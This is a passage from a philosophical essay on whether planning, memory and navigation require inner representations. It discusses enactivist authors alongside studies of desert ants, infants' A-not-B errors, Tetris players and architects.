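He also argues that representationalists are not entitled to raise the challenge. They think that ordinary vision works from ambiguous signals, so by their own standards seeing a ball is already representation-hungry. If simple robots can sense and act without representations, as Clark and Toribio concede, then some representation-hungry tasks can be done without them. This is a fair criticism of how loosely Clark and Toribio defined "abstract", but it does little to explain how anyone plans for next April, since the planner receives no signal from it.

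### Planning and remembering as skilled activity

Kiverstein and Rietveld offer the most developed alternative. They hold that higher cognition is "strictly continuous" with lower cognition, meaning that it developed gradually from simpler activity and that our ancestors did not need inner representations at any stage. Even a bacterium swimming towards more sugar is dealing with something slightly beyond its present position, and more complex creatures deal with possibilities further off.

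They treat an affordance as a relation between some aspect of the surroundings and the abilities found in a way of life, so a watch affords telling the time to people who keep appointments. Affordances also nest inside one another. In their example, a man who has to catch the 17.30 train home for dinner looks at his watch, locks his office and takes his usual route to the station. The longer activity of getting home constrains these shorter ones, each of which keeps him in touch with something around him. They see no need for a stage at which he withdraws from the world and reasons about an absent train.

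They explain remembering in a similar way. A man who pictures his childhood bedroom is, on their account, pretending to do what he used to do when he saw it, without making the movements. If he remembers green walls as blue, his re-enactment fails to resemble the original experience. But that doesn't explain why he is wrong, since a picture of Paris fails to resemble Rome without being a mistake about Rome. He is wrong because his memory is supposed to match that particular bedroom, and saying this comes close to saying that the memory represents the bedroom.

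### Planning a trip under both accounts

To compare the two accounts, suppose Mara decides in January to spend a week in April on an island she visited once, five years ago. The ferry left at 10.00 then, and she assumes it still does, but it now leaves at 9.00. Trains reach the harbour at 8.40 and 9.40. She books the later train and misses the ferry.

Kiverstein and Rietveld would describe Mara's planning as a long activity made up of shorter ones, such as opening a calendar, using a booking site and packing a bag. Her earlier trip left her ready for a boat at ten, but the harbour no longer has one at that time. Their account predicts some mistakes that a theory of inner reasoning would probably miss. On the morning of the trip, Mara may walk to the platform she uses for work. She is more likely to forget her sunglasses if she packs somewhere other than her bedroom. Mistakes like these come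 from routines and familiar places, and most people make them often.

A representationalist says that Mara has stored the departure time as 10.00 and works out the rest from it. If the crossing takes two hours, we can use this one stored time to predict several things she will do and how they will change when somebody corrects her.

| | While she thinks the boat leaves at 10.00 | After she hears that it leaves at 9.00 |
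|---|---|---|
| Train she books | arrives 9.40 | arrives 8.40 |
| When she asks her sister to meet her on the island | 12.00 | 11.00 |
| A friend offers a lift that reaches the harbour at 9.30 | she accepts | she refuses |

Nobody has offered Mara a lift to this harbour before, so she has no routine for answering. The enactivist can say that her readiness for a ten o'clock boat also covers the lift. But to predict what she does, we have to work out what would be sensible if the boat left at 10.00, which is false, just as we had to reason from something false to predict what the mouse does when its west-arm cells are switched on. Kiverstein and Rietveld themselves define a representation as a state that functions as a stand-in and can therefore be incorrect. A single state of readiness that governs the train, the sister and the lift, and that is wrong by an hour, seems to meet their definition.

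They try to avoid this result by saying that the correspondence holds between Mara's readiness and the affordances around her, rather than between an inner model and the world. That works for the man on his way to the station, because his train exists and will be there at 17.30. But an affordance is a relation to something in the surroundings, and if the company scrapped Mara's ferry last year, there is no ferry for her to be related to. If she has an old timetable in a drawer, perhaps she is coordinating with that. If she only remembers the ferry, it is hard to say what she is coordinating with.

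Both accounts can describe Mara's mistake after the fact, but the ecological account better predicts slips of routine, while the representationalist account better predicts how one false belief affects new decisions. Kiverstein and Rietveld admit that their account is incomplete. They say little about creative imagination and trace abstract thought to children's training in language.

### Plans that outlast the moment

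Schlosser thinks the debate has been too narrow, because planning poses a problem of its own. His example, vaguer than Mara's trip, is a plan to go on holiday sometime in April, somewhere with beautiful beaches. Thinking about April happens now, but the plan must also guide the person in February and March, as circumstances change, without their reconsidering the reasons each time. He argues that even if enactivists could explain thought about absent and abstract things, they could not explain how someone carries out a plan like this.

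He considers how enactivists might explain the way a plan lasts. Affordances are opportunities in the present situation, but the plan has to last through many situations. Replaying the original deliberation would work only if people did it, and someone who gets up early to catch a plane doesn't usually rehearse why they are travelling. Habits can't explain a person's first beach holiday. Some enactivists identify an intention with an attractor, a condition towards which a dynamical system tends to move. If the attractor belongs to the person and surroundings together, it won't last, because the surroundings keep changing. If it belongs to the person alone, it is a lasting inner state.

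That leaves dispositions, or tendencies to act in certain ways in certain conditions. Schlosser allows that a simple intention could be one. For example, deciding to invite a friend to dinner when you next see her at work might just be acquiring a tendency to say the words when she appears. But he thinks the April plan can't be a tendency to act, because it doesn't yet specify any action.

This last step is too quick. A person with the April plan may turn down meetings that month, save money and stop to read about Crete. Their tendency could be a general one that produces more specific ones as they learn more. But the enactivist has trouble explaining how these tendencies fit together. The person looks for flights only after settling on a place, and if the place changes, so do the flights, the hotel and the packing. If the tendencies depend on one another in the way the parts of the plan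 do, together they begin to look like a structural representation of the plan.

Schlosser argues that representations provide the only plausible explanation of planning so far, though he doesn't claim to have proved that planning needs them. His objection to affordances doesn't fully answer Kiverstein and Rietveld, who allow for affordances that are hours ahead and across town. But someone planning a first holiday has no routine to rely on, unlike the man who catches the 17.30 as part of his evening routine.

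### How content could come from counting

In their 2017 book *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin instead trace true and false thoughts to shared practices with public symbols. On their view, claims become possible in a community whose members use symbols to say how things are and correct one another's mistakes.

Number is a good test of this view because numbers are as abstract as anything people think about, and children learn about them in public. In 2000 Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke reported that six-month-olds distinguish 8 dots from 16, but not 8 from 12. Hutto and Myin can treat this sensitivity to quantity as a response without content, like the frog's response to flies. Later, children learn to recite "one, two, three" much as they learn a nursery rhyme. In the early 1990s Karen Wynn found that many two- and three-year-olds who can recite the words and hand over one toy when asked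 for one will grab a handful when asked for three.

Adults show children how to touch each thing once, say the number words in order and stop at the last thing. They object when a child skips a plate. Eventually the child's "seven" answers the question of how many plates there are, and it is false if there are eight. Once children have this skill, they can use it without plates, for example to work out that if seven people are coming tomorrow and two don't eat meat, then five do. Many psychologists would say that the child has moved the public symbols inside. Hutto and Myin seem to reject this description. Degenaar and Myin suggest, without developing the idea, that people who have learned to think with public symbols may be able to keep thinking that way when no symbols are present, outside or inside.

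Some evidence suggests that exact thought about absent quantities depends on words. In 2008 Michael Frank and colleagues studied speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language which they found has no words for exact numbers. The participants could match a row of objects one for one while they could see it, but made mistakes once the experimenters hid it. Number words apparently help people remember exact quantities. The result doesn't show that people without these words have no contentful thoughts about quantity, because they might still represent the hidden row as "about eight".

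### Whether culture can supply what nature cannot

If a history of natural selection cannot make a frog's signal true or false, why can a history of lessons make a child's "seven" true or false? Hutto and Myin's best answer is that counting includes checking. People who doubt a count can count the plates again, and they withdraw the number if it was wrong. Eating with chopsticks, which Alksnis offered as a shared practice without content, involves no such check.

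But we then need to know what correction consists of. When a father frowns at "seven", his frown may express the thought that there are eight plates. In that case his thought already has content, which may help explain how children learn to count today but doesn't explain how the first people who counted came to have contentful thoughts. If the first corrections were only frowns and adjustments shaped by past consequences, they were the same kind of thing as the frog's behaviour. Hutto and Myin could reply that content belongs to the practice as a whole, just as coins are money because of how people treat them, even though no single exchange turns metal into money. This model is sensible, but a defender of teleosemantics can also use it to say that the content of the frog's signal belongs to the whole system of eye, tongue and evolutionary history.

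Agreement within the community can't be what makes a claim true either. If a whole village counts its sheep and agrees on 61 when there are 60, the villagers are wrong because of how many sheep there are, just as the frog's snap at a pellet is a mistake because a pellet isn't food. The villagers can pair each sheep with a pebble, find their mistake and take back what they said, whereas a frog can at most snap less often next time. This difference is a good reason to think that recognising a mistake is special, but it doesn't show that only creatures that can recognise mistakes can make them.

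### The break between basic and other minds

Hutto and Myin's view seems to divide minds too sharply. The children Wynn studied learned the meanings of the number words one at a time. A child who understands "one" and "two" but not "three" has learned part of the practice of counting. Hutto and Myin can accept that children learn gradually, but their theory has only two kinds of state, those that can be true or false and those that cannot, so they need to explain what happens in between.

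The break between cognition without content and cognition with content also occurs within individual adults. Someone glances at a table, sees that there aren't enough plates and says so. On Hutto and Myin's account, the statement has content but the seeing, as basic perception, does not, so it is unclear how the seeing could be a reason for the statement. It could cause the person to speak, as a pinprick causes someone to say "ouch", but we normally think that what people see can also show that what they say is true. Schlosser's argument about skill raises a similar difficulty in the other direction, because a contentful plan to lay eight places has to guide hand movements that supposedly involve no content.

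Kiverstein and Rietveld avoid the break by treating all cognition as skilled activity, though this makes it harder for them to explain how memories and plans can be false. In *Cultural Affordances*, Ramstead, Veissière and Kirmayer (2016) try to bridge it. They accept Hutto and Myin's view of where content comes from, and propose that people acquire it because communities direct their members' attention in regular ways, and so teach them what to expect of one another. In their example, a red traffic light affords stopping because of shared rules and not merely because cars tend to stop at it.

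### Whether the account presupposes what it explains

Ramstead and colleagues hold that learners must be able to "correctly infer" what their community expects. An inference that can be correct seems to require premises that can be true. If so, learners have content before the community's practices have given them any. Ramstead and colleagues allow the inference to be implicit and model it with predictive processing, which some theorists interpret without content. On that interpretation, however, they need another explanation of what makes the inference correct.

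Schlosser makes a similar charge about planning. To learn words by imitation or in a shared game, a child must cooperate with someone, and he thinks cooperation requires the ability to form and pursue intentions. He relies on Michael Tomasello and colleagues, who argued in 2005 that shared plans come before language and make it possible. If that is right, nobody can explain planning as something people acquire with language. Enactivists can answer that babies take turns and follow another person's gaze without planning, and that this is enough to start learning words. Schlosser recognises that some of them will say this, and he doesn't base his case on the claim about cooperation.

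In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) argues that enactivists must explain how certain inner states first arose if two conditions hold. The first is that reasoning about absent or abstract things involves states that a person uses according to what they are about. The second is that engagement with present surroundings cannot account for this. Wu doesn't insist that the conditions hold. Wu also finds the same gap in other theories, including teleosemantics and the view that people think in an inner language, because each starts from a creature whose inner states already guide it as representations would. The challenge therefore does not favour representationalists, who must also explain how the first representations arose.

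The charge is incomplete as a criticism of Hutto and Myin. Wu treats the hard problem of content as their admission that they cannot explain the move to contentful thought, but Hutto and Myin posed it as a problem for people who attribute content to basic minds. Wu also discusses only their 2013 book, not the account of shared practices they published in 2017. To show that this account is circular, a critic would have to establish that children, or our ancestors, needed contentful thoughts to join the practices.

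That depends partly on what creatures without language can do. If some of them can prepare for an absent thing in a way they have never practised, Hutto and Myin must either explain such planning without content or accept that content can exist before language.

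## Studies of search, memory and planning

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* looks for dead insects on the bare salt pans of Tunisia, and may wander more than 100 metres before it finds one. It then runs back to its nest in a nearly straight line, often over ground it has never crossed, even though the nest is usually out of sight when it sets off. It does this by path integration, which means keeping track of how far it has walked in each direction and combining these stretches into a single direction and distance home.

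### Ants on stilts

Ants get their direction from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested whether ants measure distance by their steps. They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel from the nest to a feeder, then caught them at the feeder and lengthened some ants' legs with stilts made of pig bristles and cut others' legs to stumps. Each ant then carried a piece of food home along a second channel with no nest. The researchers noted where it stopped running straight and began pacing back and forth, as ants do when they can't find the nest.

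The table gives the median distance for 25 ants in each group.

| Legs | First walk home after the change | Walk home from a later trip |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |
| Normal | 10.20 m | not applicable |

On the later trip, the ants walked both out and back on their altered legs, and they judged the distance correctly. So they went wrong on the first walk because their strides were a different length than on the way out, not because the stilts and stumps stopped them measuring distance.

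However, the ants probably don't just count strides. A normal stride was 13.0 millimetres long, so 10.2 metres takes about 785 strides. The same number of strides would carry an ant on stilts, at 14.8 millimetres each, only 11.6 metres. The team's fuller analysis the next year, which allowed for body size and stepping rate, predicted that ants on stilts would go 31.5% too far, but they went 50% too far. Ants on stumps also fell further short than predicted.

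Still, an ant on stilts ran 5 metres past the 10-metre point before stopping, though nothing in the channel marked either place. Something it retained from the outward trip must have determined where it stopped.

### Whether the ant represents its home

Lande (2017), in *O Ant, Where Art Thou?*, explains how an animal can get home reliably without knowing where home is. As a child lost in a large shop, Lande walked to a wall and followed it round to the entrance, a method that worked without requiring knowledge of where the entrance was. Following the philosopher Tyler Burge, Lande suggests that an ant may only be tracking the stress on its joints and the pattern of light on its eyes. On this account, it turns until the light falls the right way, walks until its joints have had enough stress, and starts searching. The psychologist Randy Gallistel, by contrast, takes path integration as evidence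 that ants represent space.

Burge's description suits an ant in a straight channel better than one on a winding search. An ant that walks 3 metres north and then 4 metres east has stressed its joints over 7 metres of walking, but its nest is only 5 metres away. To stop in the right place, it has to combine distance with direction as it goes.

*The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation* describes a model of how an insect's brain could do this. A wave of activity runs across two sets of eight columns of cells. The position of the wave's peak gives a direction, and its height gives a distance. Such waves add up in the same way as the stretches of a journey. If θ is a direction measured clockwise from north, then

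3 cos θ + 4 cos(θ − 90°) = 5 cos(θ − 53°).

The combined wave has a height of 5 and peaks at 53 degrees east of north, matching the ant's distance and direction from its nest. If real ants work like this, they have a structural representation, since the pattern of activity has the same geometry as the journey. But the experiment with stilts didn't record the ants' brain activity, so it can't confirm the model.

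More recent evidence suggests that the ant uses its record for more than deciding when to stop. Ants find the nest entrance by following the carbon dioxide that drifts from it, but other colonies' nests also give off carbon dioxide, and their residents attack strangers. For *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants*, Spehr, Eschenhagen and Knaden (2026) caught ants at a feeder 12 metres from the nest and moved them to a distant field. They recaptured some ants after 2 metres of walking in the homeward direction and others after all 12, then released each ant half a metre downwind of its own nest.

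Of the ants that had walked the full distance, 97% followed the plume immediately. Over 90% of those with 10 metres still to go ignored it and kept running away from the nest. Heat made no significant difference. After two hours in the sun, during which fourteen ants died, 76% of the survivors with 10 metres left still ignored the plume.

These ants were half a metre from home, but they ran and responded to the smell like ants 10 metres away. This is close to the mismatch neuroscientists would like to produce in a mouse. A representationalist will say the ants' record of their position was false. A radical enactivist can say the outward trip left them ready to run 12 metres, and evolution has linked this readiness to ignoring smells. The second explanation is reasonable, because ignoring the plume is probably a built-in response rather than something an ant works out.

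The effect of the record also depends on what the ant is doing. Spehr and colleagues let other ants run the full distance and then search until they were 10 metres from where the nest should have been. When released near their own nest, 70% of these ants followed the plume into it. The researchers don't know whether the ants keep separate records for homing and searching or use one record in two ways. One record used in two ways would be better evidence of a representation.

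Fruit flies seem to find their way back to a smell by storing a direction, which is much less than a map but enough to guide them towards something they can't sense. In *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026) had tethered flies walk on a floating ball in the dark, in an airstream that smelled of vinegar whenever the fly was inside a virtual corridor. The flies followed the corridor's edge, repeatedly leaving it and returning by fairly direct paths. When the researchers removed a corridor while a fly was outside it, the fly kept walking in the direction that had previously led back, sometimes for hundreds of millimetres, suggesting that it had stored the direction but not the distance. Some cells in the fly's brain signalled this direction while it was out of the smell.

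Biologists have argued for decades over whether insects also have cognitive maps. *No Need for a Cognitive Map* (Cruse and Wehner, 2011) describes a network that navigates by path integration and separate memories of landmarks. *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee* (Patel, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that walking bumblebees can store the directions and distances of several routes and recall them at a familiar place, an ability that a map would require. According to Dhein (2023), both camps accept that insects have neural representations of their surroundings but disagree about whether insects combine these into a map. Hutto and Myin therefore can't cite the opponents of insect maps in support of their own view.

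### The A-not-B error

Human infants make a well-known mistake when searching over only a few centimetres. An experimenter hides a toy under a lid at place A, and the infant reaches for it. After several rounds, the experimenter hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. After a short delay, infants of eight to ten months usually reach for A, but by twelve months they reach for B. Adele Diamond reported in 1985 that the delay needed to produce the error rises from under 2 seconds at seven and a half months to over 10 seconds at twelve months.

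Jean Piaget, who devised the task, thought that younger infants don't yet understand that objects exist independently of their own actions. Longo and Bertenthal (2006) list findings that this explanation doesn't easily account for. Infants also make the error when the lids are transparent and when the object isn't hidden. They even make it when there is no object and the experimenter only draws attention to the lids, so in that case they can hardly be wrong about where a hidden object is.

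### The dynamic field model

In 2001 Esther Thelen, Gregor Schöner, Christian Scheier and Linda Smith published a model that explains the error without mentioning what infants believe about objects. Smith and Thelen, in *Development as a dynamic system*, describe how it works. The model is a row of points, each corresponding to a place the infant could reach for. Each point has a level of activation, u, which changes according to a rule of roughly this form:

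τ × (rate of change of u) = −u + h + input + influence of the other points.

The −u term makes activation fade towards the resting level h, and τ sets how fast activation changes. Active points excite their near neighbours and inhibit those farther off, so one peak tends to suppress the others. When a peak crosses a threshold, the infant reaches for the corresponding place.

On the first trial, the lids provide a little input at both places. Hiding the toy at A adds a strong but brief input there, so a peak forms and the infant reaches for A. That reach leaves a memory trace, which adds some input at A on the next trial. Each further reach for A strengthens the trace.

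When the experimenter hides the toy at B, activation at B rises sharply and then fades, while the trace at A remains. Suppose the input at B starts at 8 and halves every second, and the trace at A contributes a steady 3. After one second, B is at 4, still above A, so an infant who reaches then will get the toy. After two seconds, B has fallen to 2, and the infant will reach for A instead. This example ignores how the points influence one another, but it shows why the error depends on the delay. Infants who can reach immediately do tend to choose correctly.

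To model older infants, the researchers raise the resting level, h. The points near B can then keep one another active after the input has faded, so the peak at B lasts through the delay. But in harder conditions, the trace can still determine where a child searches. Smith and Thelen report that two-year-olds who had repeatedly dug up a toy at one place in a sandbox went back there after a 10-second delay, though they had watched someone bury it elsewhere.

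### Standing up and wearing weights

The most surprising support for the model comes from experiments that changed infants' posture or the weight of their arms between the A and B trials. In one, infants sat for the A trials and an adult stood them up for the B trials. In another, they wore wrist weights during either the A trials or the B trials, but not both. Either change reduced the error so much that eight- and ten-month-olds searched like infants two or three months older.

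If the infants thought the toy was at A, it is hard to see why a lighter arm would correct them. Smith and Thelen conclude that the relevant memories are "in the language of the body". *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* recommends this kind of experiment generally, because disturbing one part of a system can show what it contributes.

Standing an infant up also changes what it sees, and Lew, Hopkins and colleagues (2007), in *Postural change effects on infants' AB task performance*, asked whether the effect is visual, postural or spatial. The wrist weights avoid most of this problem because they don't change what the infant sees. Even so, a memory can depend on bodily or other circumstances and still be a representation. For example, people often remember what they went upstairs for only when they return to the room where they thought of it, but this doesn't show that the memory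 had no content.

Critics have also questioned how well the model fits the task and how embodied it is. *Looking closely at infants*, a commentary on the 2001 paper, objects that the procedures behind the model differ from the standard task in several key ways, and that the paper dismisses the prefrontal cortex too easily. Munakata, Sahni and Yerys (2001), in *An embodied theory in search of a body*, doubt that the model is as embodied as its builders intended. The row of points contains places to reach for, but no arm with a weight. The modellers account for the effects of standing up or wearing weights by reducing the trace's influence on the B trials, so the equation alone doesn't explain why these changes matter.

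### Looking in the right place and reaching in the wrong one

Infants seem to know much more about hidden objects when researchers measure how long they look. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung up and back like a drawbridge, with a box behind it. The infants looked longer when the screen swung through a half-circle, as if the box had vanished, than when it stopped against the box. Many psychologists concluded that infants represent an object they can't see and expect it to stay solid. Susan Rivera and colleagues argued in 1999 that infants may simply prefer to watch a screen that moves farther.

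A later study is more directly relevant to the A-not-B error, and its result is harder to explain by a preference for movement. In 1988 Baillargeon and Marcia Graber hid an object in one of two places while eight-month-olds watched. Fifteen seconds later, a hand brought the object out. The infants looked longer if it came from the wrong place. They had apparently retained something about where the object went for longer than the delays that make infants of that age reach for the wrong lid.

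Toddlers do worse on search tasks than they should if looking shows what infants know. In *Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events*, Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000) turned looking-time experiments into search tasks and tested 153 two-year-olds in total. In one task, a ball fell behind a screen, where a hidden shelf would stop it. The children failed to search above the shelf, even though much younger infants seem surprised when objects pass through shelves.

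Yuko Munakata explains such conflicts by proposing that memories vary in strength, and that a weak one may be enough to direct a look but not a reach. Supporters of the dynamic approach reply that there is no single fact about what a child really knows, because looking and reaching combine different inputs and different histories. Both sides accept that something about the hidden object persists in the infant. Munakata's explanation makes a clearer prediction, that anything that strengthens the memory should also improve reaching.

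Reaching isn't always worse than looking, either. Hespos, Gredebäck and colleagues (2009) describe infants who reach ahead of a moving object to intercept it. Briefly hiding the object disturbs six-month-olds' reaches, but less when the lights go out than when the object passes behind a screen, though it is equally invisible in both cases. Perhaps the visible screen competes with what the infant has retained, much as the trace at A competes with the peak at B.

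### Whether the memory trace is a representation

A representationalist can object that the dynamic field model already contains representations. The trace at A lasts between trials and affects what the infant does next, and the rest of the model responds to it.

The trace is a weak candidate for an internal representation because it depends on where the infant has reached before, and would be the same whether or not the toy had ever been there. It makes the infant more likely to reach towards A without misrepresenting anything. In this way it is like the curved path that the woman in Degenaar and Myin's example walks around a sideboard that is no longer there.

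The lasting peak at B is a stronger candidate for a representation. It forms because the toy went under that lid, continues after input from the toy stops, and guides the hand to the right place. If someone secretly moved the toy during the delay, the peak would guide the hand to the wrong place. This fits Baker and colleagues' criteria well. Dineva and Schöner (2017) also use the word in a later version of the model, describing the fields as "representing reaching direction". As with the Watt governor, describing a system by its dynamics doesn't rule out an internal representation.

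Radical enactivists can accept the peak and deny that it has content, as they do with the frog's signal. But they can no longer use the model to show that searching for a hidden toy needs no inner stand-in. In *Embodied cognition perspectives within early executive function development*, a review of early self-control, Pearce and Miller (2025) are sympathetic to explanations that involve the body, but find that radical embodied cognition does not yet give the brain a clear alternative role. They therefore favour combining it with theories of information processing.

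### Turning pieces on the screen

Adults often avoid remembering or imagining something by changing what is in front of them. In the game Tetris, pieces made of four squares fall down the screen, and the player turns and shifts them to fill the gaps at the bottom. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio reported in 1994 that players often turn a piece before they could have worked out where it should go, and turn it more than they need to. Choosing the button, pressing it and seeing the piece turned by 90 degrees took about 0.3 seconds in total, while turning the piece mentally would have taken about a second. Players also sometimes moved a piece to the side wall and back before dropping it from high up, apparently to check that it was in the right column.

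Kirsh and Maglio called these moves epistemic actions, because players make them to find something out rather than to get the piece closer to its place. For an enactivist, the game shows that thinking can take place partly on the screen. The player moves a piece into a new position to see how it looks there, instead of imagining it there.

But Kirsh and Maglio said that turning the piece helps because it saves mental work, so they assumed that players could do this work in their heads. Other experiments suggest that people can. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pictures of two objects at different angles and asked whether they were the same shape. People could not physically turn the pictured objects, and the time they took to answer rose steadily with the angle between the objects, as if they were turning one of them in their minds.

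Marc Destefano and colleagues found in 2011 that extra moves in Tetris became less common as players became more expert. Experts may rotate pieces mentally more efficiently, or they may see at once where a piece fits. The second possibility would fit a Gibsonian account, but the count of button presses can't distinguish between the two.

### Imagining a reach with a rod

Iris van Rooij, Raoul Bongers and Pim Haselager tried in 2002 to explain an imagined action without representations. They handed people rods of different lengths, one after another, and asked them to judge, without reaching, whether they could touch a distant object with each. The rods got longer in some series and shorter in others.

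If people simply compared each rod with the distance, they should change their answer at the same length in both kinds of series. In fact the answers depended on what had come before, in ways that fitted a model first used for ambiguous speech sounds. The model treats the answer as a ball rolling in a landscape whose height is

V(x) = kx − x²/2 + x⁴/4.

When k is between about −0.385 and 0.385, the landscape has two valleys, one for "yes" and one for "no". Outside that range it has only one. Suppose k is (60 − length) ÷ 10, with the length in centimetres. As the rods get longer, the ball stays in the "no" valley until that valley disappears, at about 64 centimetres. As they get shorter, it stays in the "yes" valley until about 56 centimetres. A 60-centimetre rod can therefore get either answer, depending on whether the rods have been getting longer or shorter. The full model also lets repeated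 answers change k, so that people can switch early instead of late.

The model describes the switch between answers well, but it doesn't explain how people judge reach. The researchers made k depend on the rod's length but left out how a person relates that length to the object's distance. A representationalist would propose an internal representation to explain that step. A tendency to repeat one's last answer would also produce late switching, whether or not people used representations to judge reach.

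A Gibsonian can doubt that the task is representation-hungry. The rod was in the person's hand and the object was in front of them, so only the movement was absent. Being able to touch the object with the rod is an affordance, like being able to climb a step. A harder test would be to describe the rod over the phone and ask about an object in another room.

### Architects at work

Architects spend months on buildings that don't exist yet, so their work is a natural test of the account of planning that Kiverstein and Rietveld defend. In 2017 Erik Rietveld and Anne Ardina Brouwers published an ethnography of RAAAF, the Amsterdam studio that Rietveld had founded with his brother Ronald. It describes how the architects worked with drawings, models, materials and one another. According to Rietveld and Brouwers, an architect feels that something about a design isn't right and changes it until the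 situation improves, much as a person looking at a painting steps back to see it better. They treat the architects' imagining and planning as made up of such adjustments.

Observation of this kind records things a laboratory task would leave out, such as how a remark from a colleague or an accident with a model changes the design. It also shows that architects rarely plan with nothing in front of them. But it can't rule out that they also have inner images of the building. An architect who pushes a cardboard wall back by a centimetre may be responding to the model or comparing it with the building they have in mind, and both would look the same to an observer. The feeling that a design isn't right yet also suggests a standard it fails to meet, like the song a young bird tries to match. Rietveld was studying his own studio in support of his own theory, so independent observers might have noticed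 different things.

To find out whether the drawings and models replace inner images, researchers would have to take them away. Zafer Bilda, John Gero and Terry Purcell did something like this in 2006. Three expert architects designed a house while blindfolded and drew it only at the end, and on another occasion they sketched as they worked. The researchers found no significant difference between the resulting designs. With only three architects they could easily have missed one, but all three managed to design a house without sketching as they worked. An enactivist can say that the architects were re-enacting what they do when they draw, but they still had to keep track of where the rooms were for most of an hour without a drawing.
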